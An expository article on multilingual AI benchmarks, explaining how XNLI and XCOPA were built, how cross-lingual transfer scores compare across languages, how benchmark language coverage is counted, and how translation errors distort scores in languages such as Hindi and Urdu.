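# Multilingual benchmarks and what they show about a model's ability in each language

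## What XNLI and XCOPA test and how they were made

A multilingual benchmark is a test, or a set of tests, that researchers give to an AI language model in several languages. Language models learn from text, and some languages have far more of it than others. English made up 78% of the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, while French made up 3.3%, Thai 0.04% and Swahili 0.005%, according to *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Developers still offer such models to speakers of all these languages, and benchmark results are the main public evidence of how well the models serve them. The results are often given as a single average across languages, so someone who needs to know about Swahili alone has to work out what the average implies for Swahili, starting with what the test contained and where its questions came from.

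XNLI (Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference) dates from 2018 and covers 15 languages. XCOPA (Cross-lingual Choice of Plausible Alternatives) followed in 2020 and covers 11. Researchers built both by translating English questions. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, credit XNLI with setting the pattern that XCOPA and several later tests adopted, so XNLI's strengths and weaknesses recur in much of what developers report today.

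### The two tasks

Each question, or item, in XNLI consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide how they relate. One English item has the premise "You don't have to stay there" and the hypothesis "You can leave". If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true, so the correct label is entailment. If the hypothesis were "You must stay", the label would be contradiction. If it were "You will leave tomorrow", the label would be neutral, because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out. With three labels, random guessing gets about a third of the items right.

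XCOPA tests reasoning about cause and effect in everyday life. Each item has a premise, a question about its cause or its result, and two alternatives, so random guessing gets about half right. For example, the premise "The girl found a bug in her cereal" comes with the question "What happened as a result?" and the alternatives "She poured milk in the bowl" and "She lost her appetite." The text does not link the bug to the appetite, so the model has to infer the link from general knowledge of how people behave. A wrong answer in Swahili can therefore mean that the model lacks that knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but could not read the Swahili. The Swahili score alone cannot separate these explanations, but comparing it with the score on the same items in English helps, which is a large part of the reason for translating the items.

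### How XNLI came about

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) based *XNLI* on MultiNLI, an English collection of inference pairs that many groups already used for training. MultiNLI's test portion was private, so they gathered new English material by the same procedure. They drew 250 sentences from each of ten sources. Nine came from a corpus of American English that includes telephone calls, letters, government documents and *Slate* magazine articles, and the tenth was the 1922 novel *Captain Blood*. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for every sentence, one for each label, which produced 7,500 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each pair, and the majority among their labels and the writer's became the official answer. The team kept and marked the 7% of pairs in which no label won three votes.

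Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, so that a hypothesis would not pick up context that the English lacked. The team reused the English labels, although translation can change how two sentences relate. They checked for this on a small sample in French, where annotators recovered the official label 83% of the time, against 85% for the English originals. The corpus has 112,500 pairs across the 15 languages. Each language has 2,490 pairs for development, which researchers use while adjusting a system, and 5,010 for the final test.

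XNLI is a parallel test, with the same items in every language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) prints one item in several languages. Its English sentence "And he said, Mama, I'm home" is "und er hat gesagt, Mama ich bin daheim" in German and "Naye akasema, Mama, niko nyumbani" in Swahili. It is paired with a sentence about a boy who calls his mother when he gets off the school bus, and the pair is labelled neutral in every language.

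Conneau and colleagues gave several reasons for translating the items rather than having speakers of each language write their own. Speakers of different languages might have slightly different intuitions about how to write a hypothesis that fits a label, and the items would then differ in ways unrelated to the model. Translation also let the team rely on English-speaking workers it already trusted, without training new workers in each language. And it allowed mixed pairs, such as an Arabic premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis, though the team did not try these out.

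The main benefit of parallel items is that scores can be compared across languages. If a model gets 80% in English and 60% in Swahili, the Swahili questions can't have been harder unless the translators made them so. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the translations preserving difficulty, which has to be true separately for each language.

Conneau and colleagues acknowledged that a translated corpus does not capture cultural differences. They cited earlier research on sentiment, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. One study compared human judgements of Arabic sentences with judgements of their English translations and traced most of the disagreement to culture. Another applied an English-trained classifier to Spanish text translated into English and found that culture explained most of the loss in accuracy. XNLI cannot measure such effects because its Swahili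 items are translations of American material. The Swahili sample in the paper, for example, comes from a telephone conversation in the American corpus and describes a plastic weapon that fires bullets. A good Swahili score is stronger evidence that a model can follow sentences like that one than that it can understand what Swahili speakers write to each other.

### How XCOPA came about

In *XCOPA*, Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) applied the same basic idea to COPA, an English test from 2011, but changed the procedure. They had COPA's 100 validation items (the equivalent of XNLI's development pairs) and 500 test items translated into Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They chose the languages for variety, one from each of 11 families, and gave less weight to how much digital text each language has. They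 reasoned that languages with a lot of text tend to be related to one another, so an average over them makes a model look better than it is.

One translator handled each XCOPA language from start to finish. The team had tried crowdsourcing and found that low cost and short deadlines led to poor translations. The translators were native speakers with fluent English and at least an undergraduate education, and each worked 12 to 20 hours at about £15 an hour. For each item, they read the English and chose the correct alternative, then translated the premise and both alternatives so that the same one stayed correct.

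This procedure also produced 11 independent sets of labels. Ponti and colleagues measured the agreement among them with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.921 on the validation items and 0.911 on the test items, which is conventionally considered almost perfect agreement.

The translators made their choices from the English text, so their high agreement shows that the English items have clear answers, not that the answers are still clear in Tamil or Quechua. Testing that requires people to label the translations, which the team did in Italian, where four native speakers reached a kappa of 0.917 on the translated test items. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reprints the translators' rates of agreement with the majority label, such as 94.8% for Quechua and 99% for Swahili,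 as human accuracy in each language. These rates are better understood as estimates of how often educated bilinguals agree about the English originals.

COPA's original writers were Americans, and some of the things they mention are unfamiliar elsewhere. Ponti and colleagues list bowling balls, mortgages, parallel parking and a judge's gavel as examples. Where the target language had no natural equivalent, translators could use a loanword, describe the thing, or substitute something more familiar that could play the same causal role. The guidelines suggest replacing a peach with a santol, a Southeast Asian fruit, where readers would not know peaches. The Tamil and Haitian Creole versions replace a faucet with a pipe. Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese have no grammatical tense, so the translators usually left readers to infer when events happened, as a native writer would.

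This freedom probably makes XCOPA's sentences more natural than a literal translation would have been, but it also makes the items slightly less alike across languages, and that likeness is what makes a parallel test attractive. The items' social assumptions remain mostly unchanged. One of the few items on which the translators disagreed for cultural reasons depends on knowing what happens in an American courtroom after the judge bangs the gavel. Most disagreements (87.5%) arose because the item was ambiguous in any language.

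### Training in English, testing elsewhere

When Conneau and colleagues built XNLI, systems had to train on many labelled pairs before they could do inference, and almost all large sets of such pairs were in English. XNLI was designed to test whether a system that had learned the task in English could do it in another language, an ability called cross-lingual transfer. The transfer is zero-shot when the system has seen no training examples of the task in the test language.

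The 2018 systems were small by present standards, and their workings show what transfer involved. An encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector), read the English premise and hypothesis separately and produced vectors *u* and *v*. A classifier received *u*, *v*, the absolute difference between them and their element-by-element product, and learned from MultiNLI to output one of the three labels. The team then froze both parts. For each other language they trained a new encoder to imitate the English one, using sentences that already existed in both languages. The training objective, which the new encoder had to make as small as possible, was

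L(x, y) = dist(x, y) − λ [dist(x_c, y) + dist(x, y_c)]

where x is the vector of the English sentence, y is the vector of its translation, x_c and y_c are vectors of unrelated sentences, and dist is ordinary straight-line distance. The first term pulls translations together and the second pushes unrelated sentences apart, with a weight λ that worked best at 0.25. Once a Swahili sentence landed close to its English counterpart, the English classifier could label Swahili pairs without having seen one.

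The competing method, translate-test, machine-translated the test items into English and used the English system to answer them. The results below are for the best encoder and for translate-test with the same architecture. The gap to English is the encoder's English score minus its score in the other language.

| Language | Zero-shot transfer (%) | Translate-test (%) | Gap to English, zero-shot (points) |
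|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | n/a | n/a |
| French | 67.7 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| Chinese | 65.8 | 68.3 | 7.9 |
| Thai | 64.1 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Urdu | 58.4 | 59.3 | 15.3 |
| Swahili | 55.7 | 61.8 | 18.0 |

Translate-test scored higher in all 14 languages, usually by a point or two and by 6.1 points in Swahili. Because both methods were tested on the same items, the comparison gives some idea of where the Swahili gap came from. About a third of the gap disappeared when Facebook's own translation system, a better source of Swahili knowledge, translated the items into English. The remaining 12 points could reflect errors in the machine translation, flaws in the Swahili items, or wording made strange by translation into Swahili and back, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

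The amount of data was very likely part of the explanation. To align the encoders, the team found between 500,000 and 2 million sentence pairs for most languages, but only 64,000 for Urdu and 42,000 for Swahili. Some of the Swahili pairs came from translations of the Quran. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or labelled data for training models, but there is no agreed threshold. Conneau and colleagues put Swahili and Urdu in this group but not Thai. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* counts a language as underrepresented when it supplies less than 0.1% of a model's training text, which includes Thai. A claim that a model does well "in low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages it covers.

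The 2018 scores also need a more realistic baseline than the 33% expected from guessing, because crowd workers who write hypotheses to fit a given label leave clues to that label. Words such as "no", "not" and "never" tend to signal contradiction, and Conneau and colleagues found a translation of at least one of them among the top two cues for that label in every language. In earlier work on English data, a system that saw only one sentence of each pair reached 53%. If such a system would do about as well in Swahili, which is uncertain, then an encoder that scored 55.7% was doing very little inference. Ponti and colleagues ran a similar check on XCOPA. With the premise hidden, their best transfer model scored between 56% and 63%, depending on the language, compared with 50% for guessing.

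By 2020 transfer no longer required a separate encoder for each language. Ponti and colleagues took multilingual models such as XLM-R, which had been trained on unlabelled text in about 100 languages, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on labelled English examples. COPA had only 400 such examples, too few to lift the models far above chance, so the team first fine-tuned on 33,000 items from a related English test of social reasoning. Even so, translate-test, in which an English-only model answers machine-translated items, beat the best multilingual model in every language compared except Thai. Translate-test could not be tried on Quechua because Google Translate did not support it.

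### From fine-tuning to prompting

Larger models can be tested without the training stage. The prompt describes the task and can also include a few solved examples, and the model writes its answer. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), an XNLI prompt starts with definitions of the three labels and an instruction to answer with only one of them, followed by six solved examples and then a premise and hypothesis in the language under test. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, presents an XCOPA item as a "situation" with two choices, and the model must pick the more likely cause or effect by answering only A or B.

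Among the earlier XCOPA results listed in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, the highest average across the 11 languages was 76.1%, from a fine-tuned English-only model tested on questions translated into English. That average counts Quechua at the guessing rate. The best fine-tuned multilingual model, mT5-XXL, averaged 74.9%. PaLM, with a handful of examples in the prompt and English reasoning steps before each answer, averaged 89.9%, but only 66.8% in Quechua.

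Prompting also changed what a score measures. Under the old procedure, everyone knew what the system had learned in English and what it had never seen in the other language. A prompted model has read large amounts of text in many languages, possibly including similar exercises, and outsiders rarely know what that text contained. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) still treat English as the source language for their comparisons, but concede that large language models offer no clean separation between training and test material. Two XNLI scores labelled "zero-shot" can also come from very different experiments. In older papers, the term usually means that the system trained on the task in English and saw no examples in the test language. In newer ones, it often means that the prompt contained no solved examples. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues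 (2025) use it this way in *COLE*, a suite of 23 French tasks that includes the French part of XNLI.

### Where current models stand

Researchers still use the original procedure for small encoders, because these models take little compute to run and are easy to fine-tune. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) compares several. The strongest in most languages, mmBERT-small, scores 85.7% on XNLI in English and 62.7% in Swahili. Both scores are well above those from 2018, but the gap between the two languages has grown from 18 points to 23. Another compact model in the comparison, EdgeCoder-Multilingual-61M, had no Thai in its training text and scores 33.9% in Thai, about what guessing would yield. Its unweighted average over all 15 languages is still 69.0%, less than two points below that of a competitor that handles Thai well.

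Large base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into an assistant, now get surprisingly low scores on XNLI. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, gives results for 14 of them, tested without solved examples and scored by which answer each model rated most probable. Their averages run from 39.6% to 46.3% on XNLI and from 55.1% to 69.9% on XCOPA. Every one of the XNLI averages is below what the 2018 encoder scored in Swahili, its weakest language. The testing procedure is a more likely explanation than poor inference, since one of the 14, Qwen3.5 27B, solves 98.7% of a standard set of programming problems but gets 45.3% on XNLI. The 2018 system had learned from a very large set of labelled pairs exactly where MultiNLI's workers drew the line between neutral and the other labels, while a base model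 without examples has to guess both that convention and the expected form of the answer. XNLI scores from before and after the move to prompting therefore should not be compared directly, and a low score from a base model is poor evidence of weakness in any particular language.

Partly for such reasons, reports on finished models now use other parallel tests. The usual mathematics test is MGSM, a set of 250 English school problems that professional translators put into ten languages. For knowledge, *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended an English collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to many languages. Xu and colleagues report results on both for the finished Apertus models and use XNLI and XCOPA for the base models.

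Bajpai and colleagues ran 20 models on two newer tests, a corrected version of MGSM and a harder relative of the knowledge test in 28 languages besides English. They concluded that both are nearly solved as measures of cross-lingual transfer, and that the field needs harder multilingual tests.

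## Counting which languages and tasks are really tested

Developers often describe a multilingual benchmark by its number of languages. XNLI has 15, and larger suites of several tests have 40, 50 or more. A suite's total usually counts every language that appears in at least one of its tests. Someone judging a model in Burmese needs to know which tests include Burmese, what tasks they cover and how many items they contain, which the total doesn't show.

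### What "covers 40 languages" means

Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) combined nine existing tests, including XNLI, into *XTREME*, which they describe as covering 40 languages from 12 families. By this they mean that each language has "gold standard data in at least one task". In *XTREME-R*, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) dropped two tests that left models little room to improve, added three harder ones, including XCOPA, and extended the suite to 50 languages. The table shows how many of the 50 languages each test includes.

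| Test | What the model does | XTREME (of 40) | XTREME-R (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiANN | Finds names in Wikipedia text | 40 | 47 |
| Universal Dependencies | Labels parts of speech | 33 | 37 |
| Tatoeba | Matches a sentence to its translation | 33 | 38 |
| XNLI | Decides how two sentences relate | 15 | 15 |
| XQuAD | Finds an answer in a passage | 11 | 11 |
| TyDiQA | Finds an answer in a passage | 9 | 9 |
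| MLQA | Finds an answer in a passage | 7 | 7 |
| PAWS-X | Decides whether two sentences mean the same | 7 | dropped |
| BUCC | Matches a sentence to its translation | 5 | dropped |
| XCOPA | Picks a likely cause or effect | n/a | 11 |
| Mewsli-X | Links a name in the news to an encyclopedia entry | n/a | 11 |
| LAReQA | Finds the sentence that answers a question | n/a | 11 |

XTREME covers 160 of the 360 possible combinations of language and test, or 44%. Half of its languages appear in three tests or fewer. Its successor, XTREME-R, covers a similar share, 197 of 500, or 39%.

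The three tests that cover the most languages involve identifying names, tagging parts of speech and matching translations, which require little reasoning. The tests of inference and question answering each cover 7 to 15 languages. Every MLQA language is also in XQuAD, and every XQuAD language is also in XNLI. Using XQuAD and MLQA alongside XNLI therefore adds evidence about some of the same 15 languages but covers no new ones.

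Burmese appears in XTREME only through WikiANN, where software rather than people labelled the names. The best of the four models that Hu and colleagues tested on it scored 54.3 out of 100 in Burmese. That score is some evidence of how well the model finds people, places and organisations in Wikipedia articles, but almost none of whether it can answer a question in Burmese. Burmese still counts as one of XTREME's 40 languages, just as German does with its eight tests.

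A paper's result tables are a better place to count the tests for each language than its own tallies. Hu and colleagues list a single test each for Burmese, Javanese, Kazakh, Tagalog and Yoruba, but their result tables contain scores on two or three tests for each of the last four.

The number of items also matters, and it varies widely between languages within one test. The part-of-speech test in XTREME has between 47 and 20,436 sentences per language, and TyDiQA has between 323 and 2,719 questions. Each language gets one row in the results, regardless of how many items it has.

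Some teams have found inexpensive ways to cover languages that a test leaves out. Hu and colleagues machine-translated XNLI and XQuAD into the missing languages, but used the translations only for analysis. Ruder and colleagues built a diagnostic set for all 50 languages of XTREME-R from sentence templates with blanks. A typical English item says that Ben is smaller than Frank and asks who is less small. The templates came to about 550 words per language, and translating them cost $4,360 in total. The set is a sensible way to test whether a model understands comparisons in Wolof, but it is a much narrower check than the question-answering tests it supplements.

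A benchmark can cover far more than 50 languages if it uses only one kind of text. The widest test in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation study, covers 1,561 language varieties, 1,289 of which have very few resources, and all of its text comes from the Bible. Together with two smaller tests, it covers more than 1,700 varieties, or somewhat more than 1,600 languages once varieties that differ only by script, region or dialect are merged. Claims about very large numbers of languages often depend on whether varieties or languages are counted.

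### How varied the languages are

A benchmark can cover 40 languages and still be a narrow sample. In XTREME, 16 of the 40 are Indo-European, and Hu and colleagues chose all 40 from the languages with the hundred largest Wikipedias, which excluded languages with little digital text. A good average score on XTREME is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability in a language outside those 40.

When Ponti and colleagues chose the languages for XCOPA, they proposed three indices of variety.

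The family index is the number of distinct language families divided by the number of languages. XNLI's 14 translated languages fall into seven families, so its index is 0.5. Eight of the languages are Indo-European, and the other six are Arabic (Afro-Asiatic), Chinese (Sino-Tibetan), Swahili (Niger-Congo), Thai (Kra-Dai), Turkish (Turkic) and Vietnamese (Austroasiatic). XCOPA's 11 languages come from 11 families, with Haitian Creole counted as a family of its own, so its index is 1.

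The geography index measures how evenly the languages spread over six regions: Africa, Australia, Eurasia, North America, South America, and Papunesia, which takes in New Guinea and the islands around it. It is the entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the languages in region i. The index is 0 when all the languages are in one region and highest when every region has the same number. Thirteen of XNLI's 14 translated languages are in Eurasia and one, Swahili, is in Africa, which gives 0.37. XCOPA has seven languages in Eurasia and one in each of four other regions, which gives 1.67. Ponti and colleagues state the maximum as the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79, but their values come out only with logarithms to base 2, for which the maximum is 2.58. XCOPA thus reaches about 65% of the possible spread. The printed range would suggest 93%.

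The typology index applies the same idea to grammar. It is the average entropy of 103 yes-or-no features from a database of the world's languages. A feature's entropy is 1 if half the languages in the sample have it and 0 if all or none do.

| Benchmark | Family (0 to 1) | Geography (0 to 2.58) | Typology (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| XNLI | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| PAWS-X | 0.66 | 0 | 0.31 |
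| XTREME | 0.38 | n/a | 0.43 |
| XTREME-R | 0.34 | n/a | 0.42 |

XNLI and XCOPA score almost the same on the typology index and differ mainly in families and regions. The inventors of the three measures meant them all to be independent of sample size, but the family index tends to fall as a benchmark grows, because a large sample eventually includes related languages. PAWS-X, with six translated languages and none outside Eurasia, scores higher than XNLI. XTREME scores far below XCOPA although it has at least as many families. A test in one language would get a perfect 1. The family index is useful for comparing benchmarks of similar size but misleading when their sizes differ.

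None of the indices accounts for the number of speakers, so Quechua counts as much as Mandarin. They also treat each language as a single variety, though speakers would want to know which variety a score refers to. Ponti and colleagues describe XCOPA's Quechua as the Eastern Apurímac variety, while Ruder and colleagues, who reuse XCOPA, list their suite's language as Cusco Quechua.

The indices also don't measure whether the test works. On WikiANN, the four models that Hu and colleagues tried scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 in Thai, but the same models got 54% to 77% of the Thai XNLI items right. A fault in the labels, or in how the data splits Thai text into words, is a much more likely explanation than a complete inability to find Thai names. Thai still counts as a covered language and adds to the diversity of the sample.

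A benchmark with more languages can still be less diverse. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) compares tests that pair text with images and finds that XM3600, with 36 languages, is much less diverse than MARVL, whose designers chose a smaller set of languages for their differences.

### Classes of language by resources

To see whether languages with fewer resources get fewer tests, researchers need a way to rank languages by their resources. Most use the classes that *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) defined for 2,485 languages. The classes are based on the amount of unlabelled text in each language, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages, and the number of labelled datasets, measured by entries in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. Each catalogue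 entry counts once, whatever its size.

The languages fell into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. Class 0, the "Left-Behinds", has 2,191 languages with virtually no data, and about a billion people speak them. Class 5, the "Winners", has seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. A language's class depends on how much data it has, not how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues open with two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 69 entries in the catalogues, and the other with 18 million native speakers and 2 entries.

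The classes are more than six years old. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of work that uses language models to grade answers, says they may understate the resources available today. It also says that several recent papers call Basque low-resource, although Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4. The survey counts languages up to class 3 as low-resource, including Indonesian and Ukrainian, while the audit described next stops at class 2 and so excludes both.

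### The 2026 audit

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent count of benchmark coverage. Its October 2026 version examines 51 benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Because 22 of the benchmarks are suites that reuse other people's data, the paper counts each pair of dataset and language only once. For example, XNLI in Swahili counts once however many suites include it.

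The team gave each benchmark's paper to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which extracted the datasets, their languages, and whether the content was a translation. For each judgement about a dataset, the model also gave a confidence rating and the passage it relied on. Human reviewers then checked the results against the original papers and corrected them, and review was compulsory where a value was missing or uncertain. This procedure is reasonable, but the team does not report how often reviewers corrected the model, which would help in judging the remaining errors.

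Of the 219 languages, 62 are from sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe, 43 from South Asia, 14 from the Americas and 2 from Oceania, which has more than 1,400 living languages. Indo-European languages account for 83 of the total. Another 39 belong to the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, and are included almost entirely because of a few suites devoted to Africa.

Neglected languages, those in resource classes 0 and 1, make up 65% of the 219 in the audit, but the depth of testing varies greatly by class. The table combines the classes of Joshi and colleagues with figures from charts in the audit, and its last column is calculated by division.

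| Class | Examples | Languages in the class | Languages in the audit | Dataset–language pairs | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | English, Japanese | 7 | 10 | 359 | 36 |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 21 | 427 | 20 |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 28 | 470 | 17 |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 17 | 344 | 20 |
| 1 | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 76 | 638 | 8 |
| 0 | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 67 | 177 | 3 |

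The audit has more languages in classes 4 and 5 than Joshi and colleagues did, and Uppadhyay and colleagues do not explain the difference. The discrepancy does not change the overall pattern.

Languages also differ in the types of tests they have. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into about 15 task categories, such as translation, mathematics, coding and safety. The 10 best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 categories, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three. In class 0, translation makes up 29% of the pairs and sentiment or other classification 25%, while coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. A developer's reported result for a class 0 language therefore most likely concerns translating or classifying sentences, which doesn't show that the model can give safe or useful advice in that language.

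The most serious gap is in safety tests, which check for problems such as toxic output and compliance with harmful requests. The audit's charts imply about 18 pairs for the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2, of which about 8 are for the 143 languages in classes 0 and 1. Most languages in these classes therefore have no safety test among the 51 benchmarks. Developers reported a multilingual safety evaluation for only four of the 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 that the team examined. Eight releases reported no multilingual benchmark, and only about half named the languages tested.

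### Which of the audit's figures hold up

The figure that readers are most likely to quote from the audit, the share of languages that appear in only one dataset, is wrong in the October version. The abstract gives it as 36% and the body as 37%, but the body also gives the count as 48 of 219, which is 22%.

An April 2026 version by Uppadhyay and colleagues shows how this probably happened. Its text lists 82 languages (37%) as appearing in only one *benchmark*, and a chart lists 48 (22%) as appearing in only one *dataset*. The counts differ because one benchmark can contain several datasets. When revising the paper, the team seems to have changed the unit and the count but kept the old percentage. Both original figures make sense, so it is safe to say that 22% of the languages have a single dataset and 37% have a single benchmark. Nobody can check a surprising score in the 48 languages with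 one dataset against another test.

Other statements in the text need similar care:

- The team puts the total number of safety pairs at roughly 25. Its charts add up to about 100, and 25 is close to the number for class 5 alone. The conclusion that poorly resourced languages have almost no safety tests survives either way.
- The team writes that the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 are typically tested in a single benchmark. Only 82 languages of any class appear in just one, so this can describe barely more than half of the 160. It fits class 0 much better than class 2, whose languages average 20 pairs each.
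- Swahili appears in the text among the high-resource languages, with 19 or more datasets. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 2. It is better described as a low-resource language that researchers test often, and a good result in Swahili is a poor guide to other languages in its class that few people test.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the totals. Fifteen of the 51 are devoted to Indian languages, which probably reflects where the team works and raises the count for South Asia. The list has no separate entry for MGSM, the mathematics test described earlier, or for INCLUDE, a test of knowledge in 44 languages, although the team found that both are among the three tests developers cite most often. It does list MMTEB, a collection of 550 tasks, but the team cannot have counted each task separately, because the whole audit has fewer than half that many datasets.

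The earlier paper *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers about forty times as many benchmarks as the audit, though the two counts are not directly comparable because the audit treats a large suite as one benchmark. A language missing from the audit may therefore still have a test somewhere, and a language listed with only one dataset has only one among these 51 benchmarks. The audit's comparisons between classes seem more reliable than its absolute counts, because a different selection of benchmarks would not easily reverse a difference as large as 36 pairs per language versus 3.

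Regional suites are often the best place to look for what the audit missed. According to *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), existing collections either concentrate on one region or include few low-resource languages. AfroBench has 22 datasets in 64 African languages, including tests of knowledge and mathematics, while MEGA has 16 datasets in 70 languages from around the world.

For a single language, the most useful part of the audit is its public dashboard, which has a page listing every dataset the team found for that language, the type of task, and whether the content is a translation. Translation status matters because 56% of all the pairs in the audit are translations from English. The list is also easier to verify than the paper's percentages, since anyone can open each dataset's original paper and check whether it contains results in the language, and on how many items.

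## Checking the test items in each language

Even if a test includes a language, its items may not work in that language. A translator may have changed an item's meaning so that the official answer no longer fits, which lowers the language's score because a model that reads the item correctly loses the point. The model's training data may also contain the item, which is known as contamination and raises the score because the model can repeat the answer without understanding the question. Readers can't detect either problem from the score alone.

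Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of sound XNLI items right, and translation has made the official label wrong in a share *f* of the items. On those items the model earns credit only when it makes a mistake that happens to match the old label. If its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, its score is about

a(1 − f) + f(1 − a)/2

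If a tenth of the items were faulty, a model that gets 90% of the sound items right and is marked right on 5% of the faulty ones would score 81.5%. Leaked items raise a model's score from *a* to *a* + *m*(1 − *a*), where *m* is the share of the answers it has memorised. A model that would otherwise get 60% would score 70% after memorising a quarter of the test.

### The check that came with XNLI

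Conneau and colleagues found one Chinese item in which the reused English label no longer fitted. The English hypothesis used "upright", which follows from a premise about standing, but the translator wrote "sitting upright", which contradicts it. The team had difficulty finding such an example and took this as a sign that such items were rare.

The team's relabelling check covered only 100 items in each language, with 85% agreement in English and 83% in French. From this, they concluded that the problem affected a "negligible" number of sentences.

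The check supports a much narrower conclusion, because with 100 items per language, the two-point difference is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Even in French, translation could have made several percent of the labels wrong. French is also one of the easier languages to find good translators for, and the team did not relabel items in any of the other 13 languages.

### Relabelling Hindi and Urdu

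Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, repeated the exercise with native speakers and 200 random items in each of English, Hindi and Urdu. Two people labelled each item independently, and if they still disagreed after a second look, a third labelled it afresh. Annotators also labelled 200 items in each of Hindi and Urdu that Google Translate had produced from the English originals.

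| Items | New label matched the official one (%) |
|---|---|
| English originals | 90.5 |
| Hindi, XNLI's human translations | 66.5 |
| Hindi, machine translations | 80 |
| Urdu, XNLI's human translations | 60 |
| Urdu, machine translations | 71 |

One Urdu item has the wrong label because of a mistranslation. The English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis is "It was a relaxing day", so the label is contradiction. The Urdu premise describes the day as *khoobsoorat* ("beautiful"), apparently because the translator kept "pretty" and dropped "scary". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so the correct label for the Urdu pair is neutral. The model answered neutral, and the benchmark counted that as an error.

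The table does not show that 40% of the Urdu items are faulty, because inference labels are partly a matter of judgement. The two annotators agreed with each other less in Hindi and Urdu (Cohen's kappa of 0.43 and 0.37) than in English (0.64). Most of their disagreements were between neutral and another label, often because the hypothesis added a detail that the premise did not mention. The model that Agrawal and colleagues tested also matched the official Urdu labels 74% of the time, more often than the native speakers did. If 40% of the labels were wrong, a model that read Urdu perfectly would score about 60%.

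Comparing human and machine translations is more informative, because the language stays the same. The machine translations kept the label more often than the human ones, by 13.5 percentage points in Hindi and 11 in Urdu, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Perhaps one in ten of XNLI's Hindi and Urdu items has a fault that Google Translate would have avoided. The total share of faulty items is probably higher, since the machine translations contain errors too.

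### Four versions of the same test

Relabelling requires native speakers, so Agrawal and colleagues also looked for a way to detect bad translations from model scores alone. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English inference data. It scored 89.3% on the English test. They then gave it four versions of the test for each other language. Taking Swahili as the example:

1. XNLI's human translation into Swahili, which is the usual zero-shot test.
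2. The same human translation, machine-translated back into English (translate-test).
3. The English originals, machine-translated into Swahili.
4. The English originals, machine-translated into Swahili and then back into English.

The scores below are for translations by Google Translate.

| Version | Language the model reads | French (%) | Hindi (%) | Swahili (%) | Urdu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
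| 1. Human translation | The test language | 83.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| 2. Human translation, then back to English | English | 83.7 | 79.2 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| 3. Machine translation | The test language | 85.3 | 82.1 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| 4. Machine translation, then back to English | English | 86.6 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

The most useful comparison is between versions 1 and 3, because the model reads Swahili in both and only the translator differs. The gap between Swahili and English falls from 16.6 points to 12.0, or by a little over a quarter. In Urdu the gap falls from 15.3 to 7.5, or by about half, and in Hindi from 12.1 to 7.2.

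The evidence that XNLI understates this model's ability is strongest for Urdu. With Google's translations, Swahili gained 4.6 points, less than Chinese (4.9), which has plenty of text and translators. When the team repeated the experiment with NLLB, an open translation model, Urdu gained 6.3 points, Hindi 4.9 and Swahili 4.3, and no other language gained more than 2.9. XNLI probably understates the model's ability in Swahili too, but by less than in Urdu.

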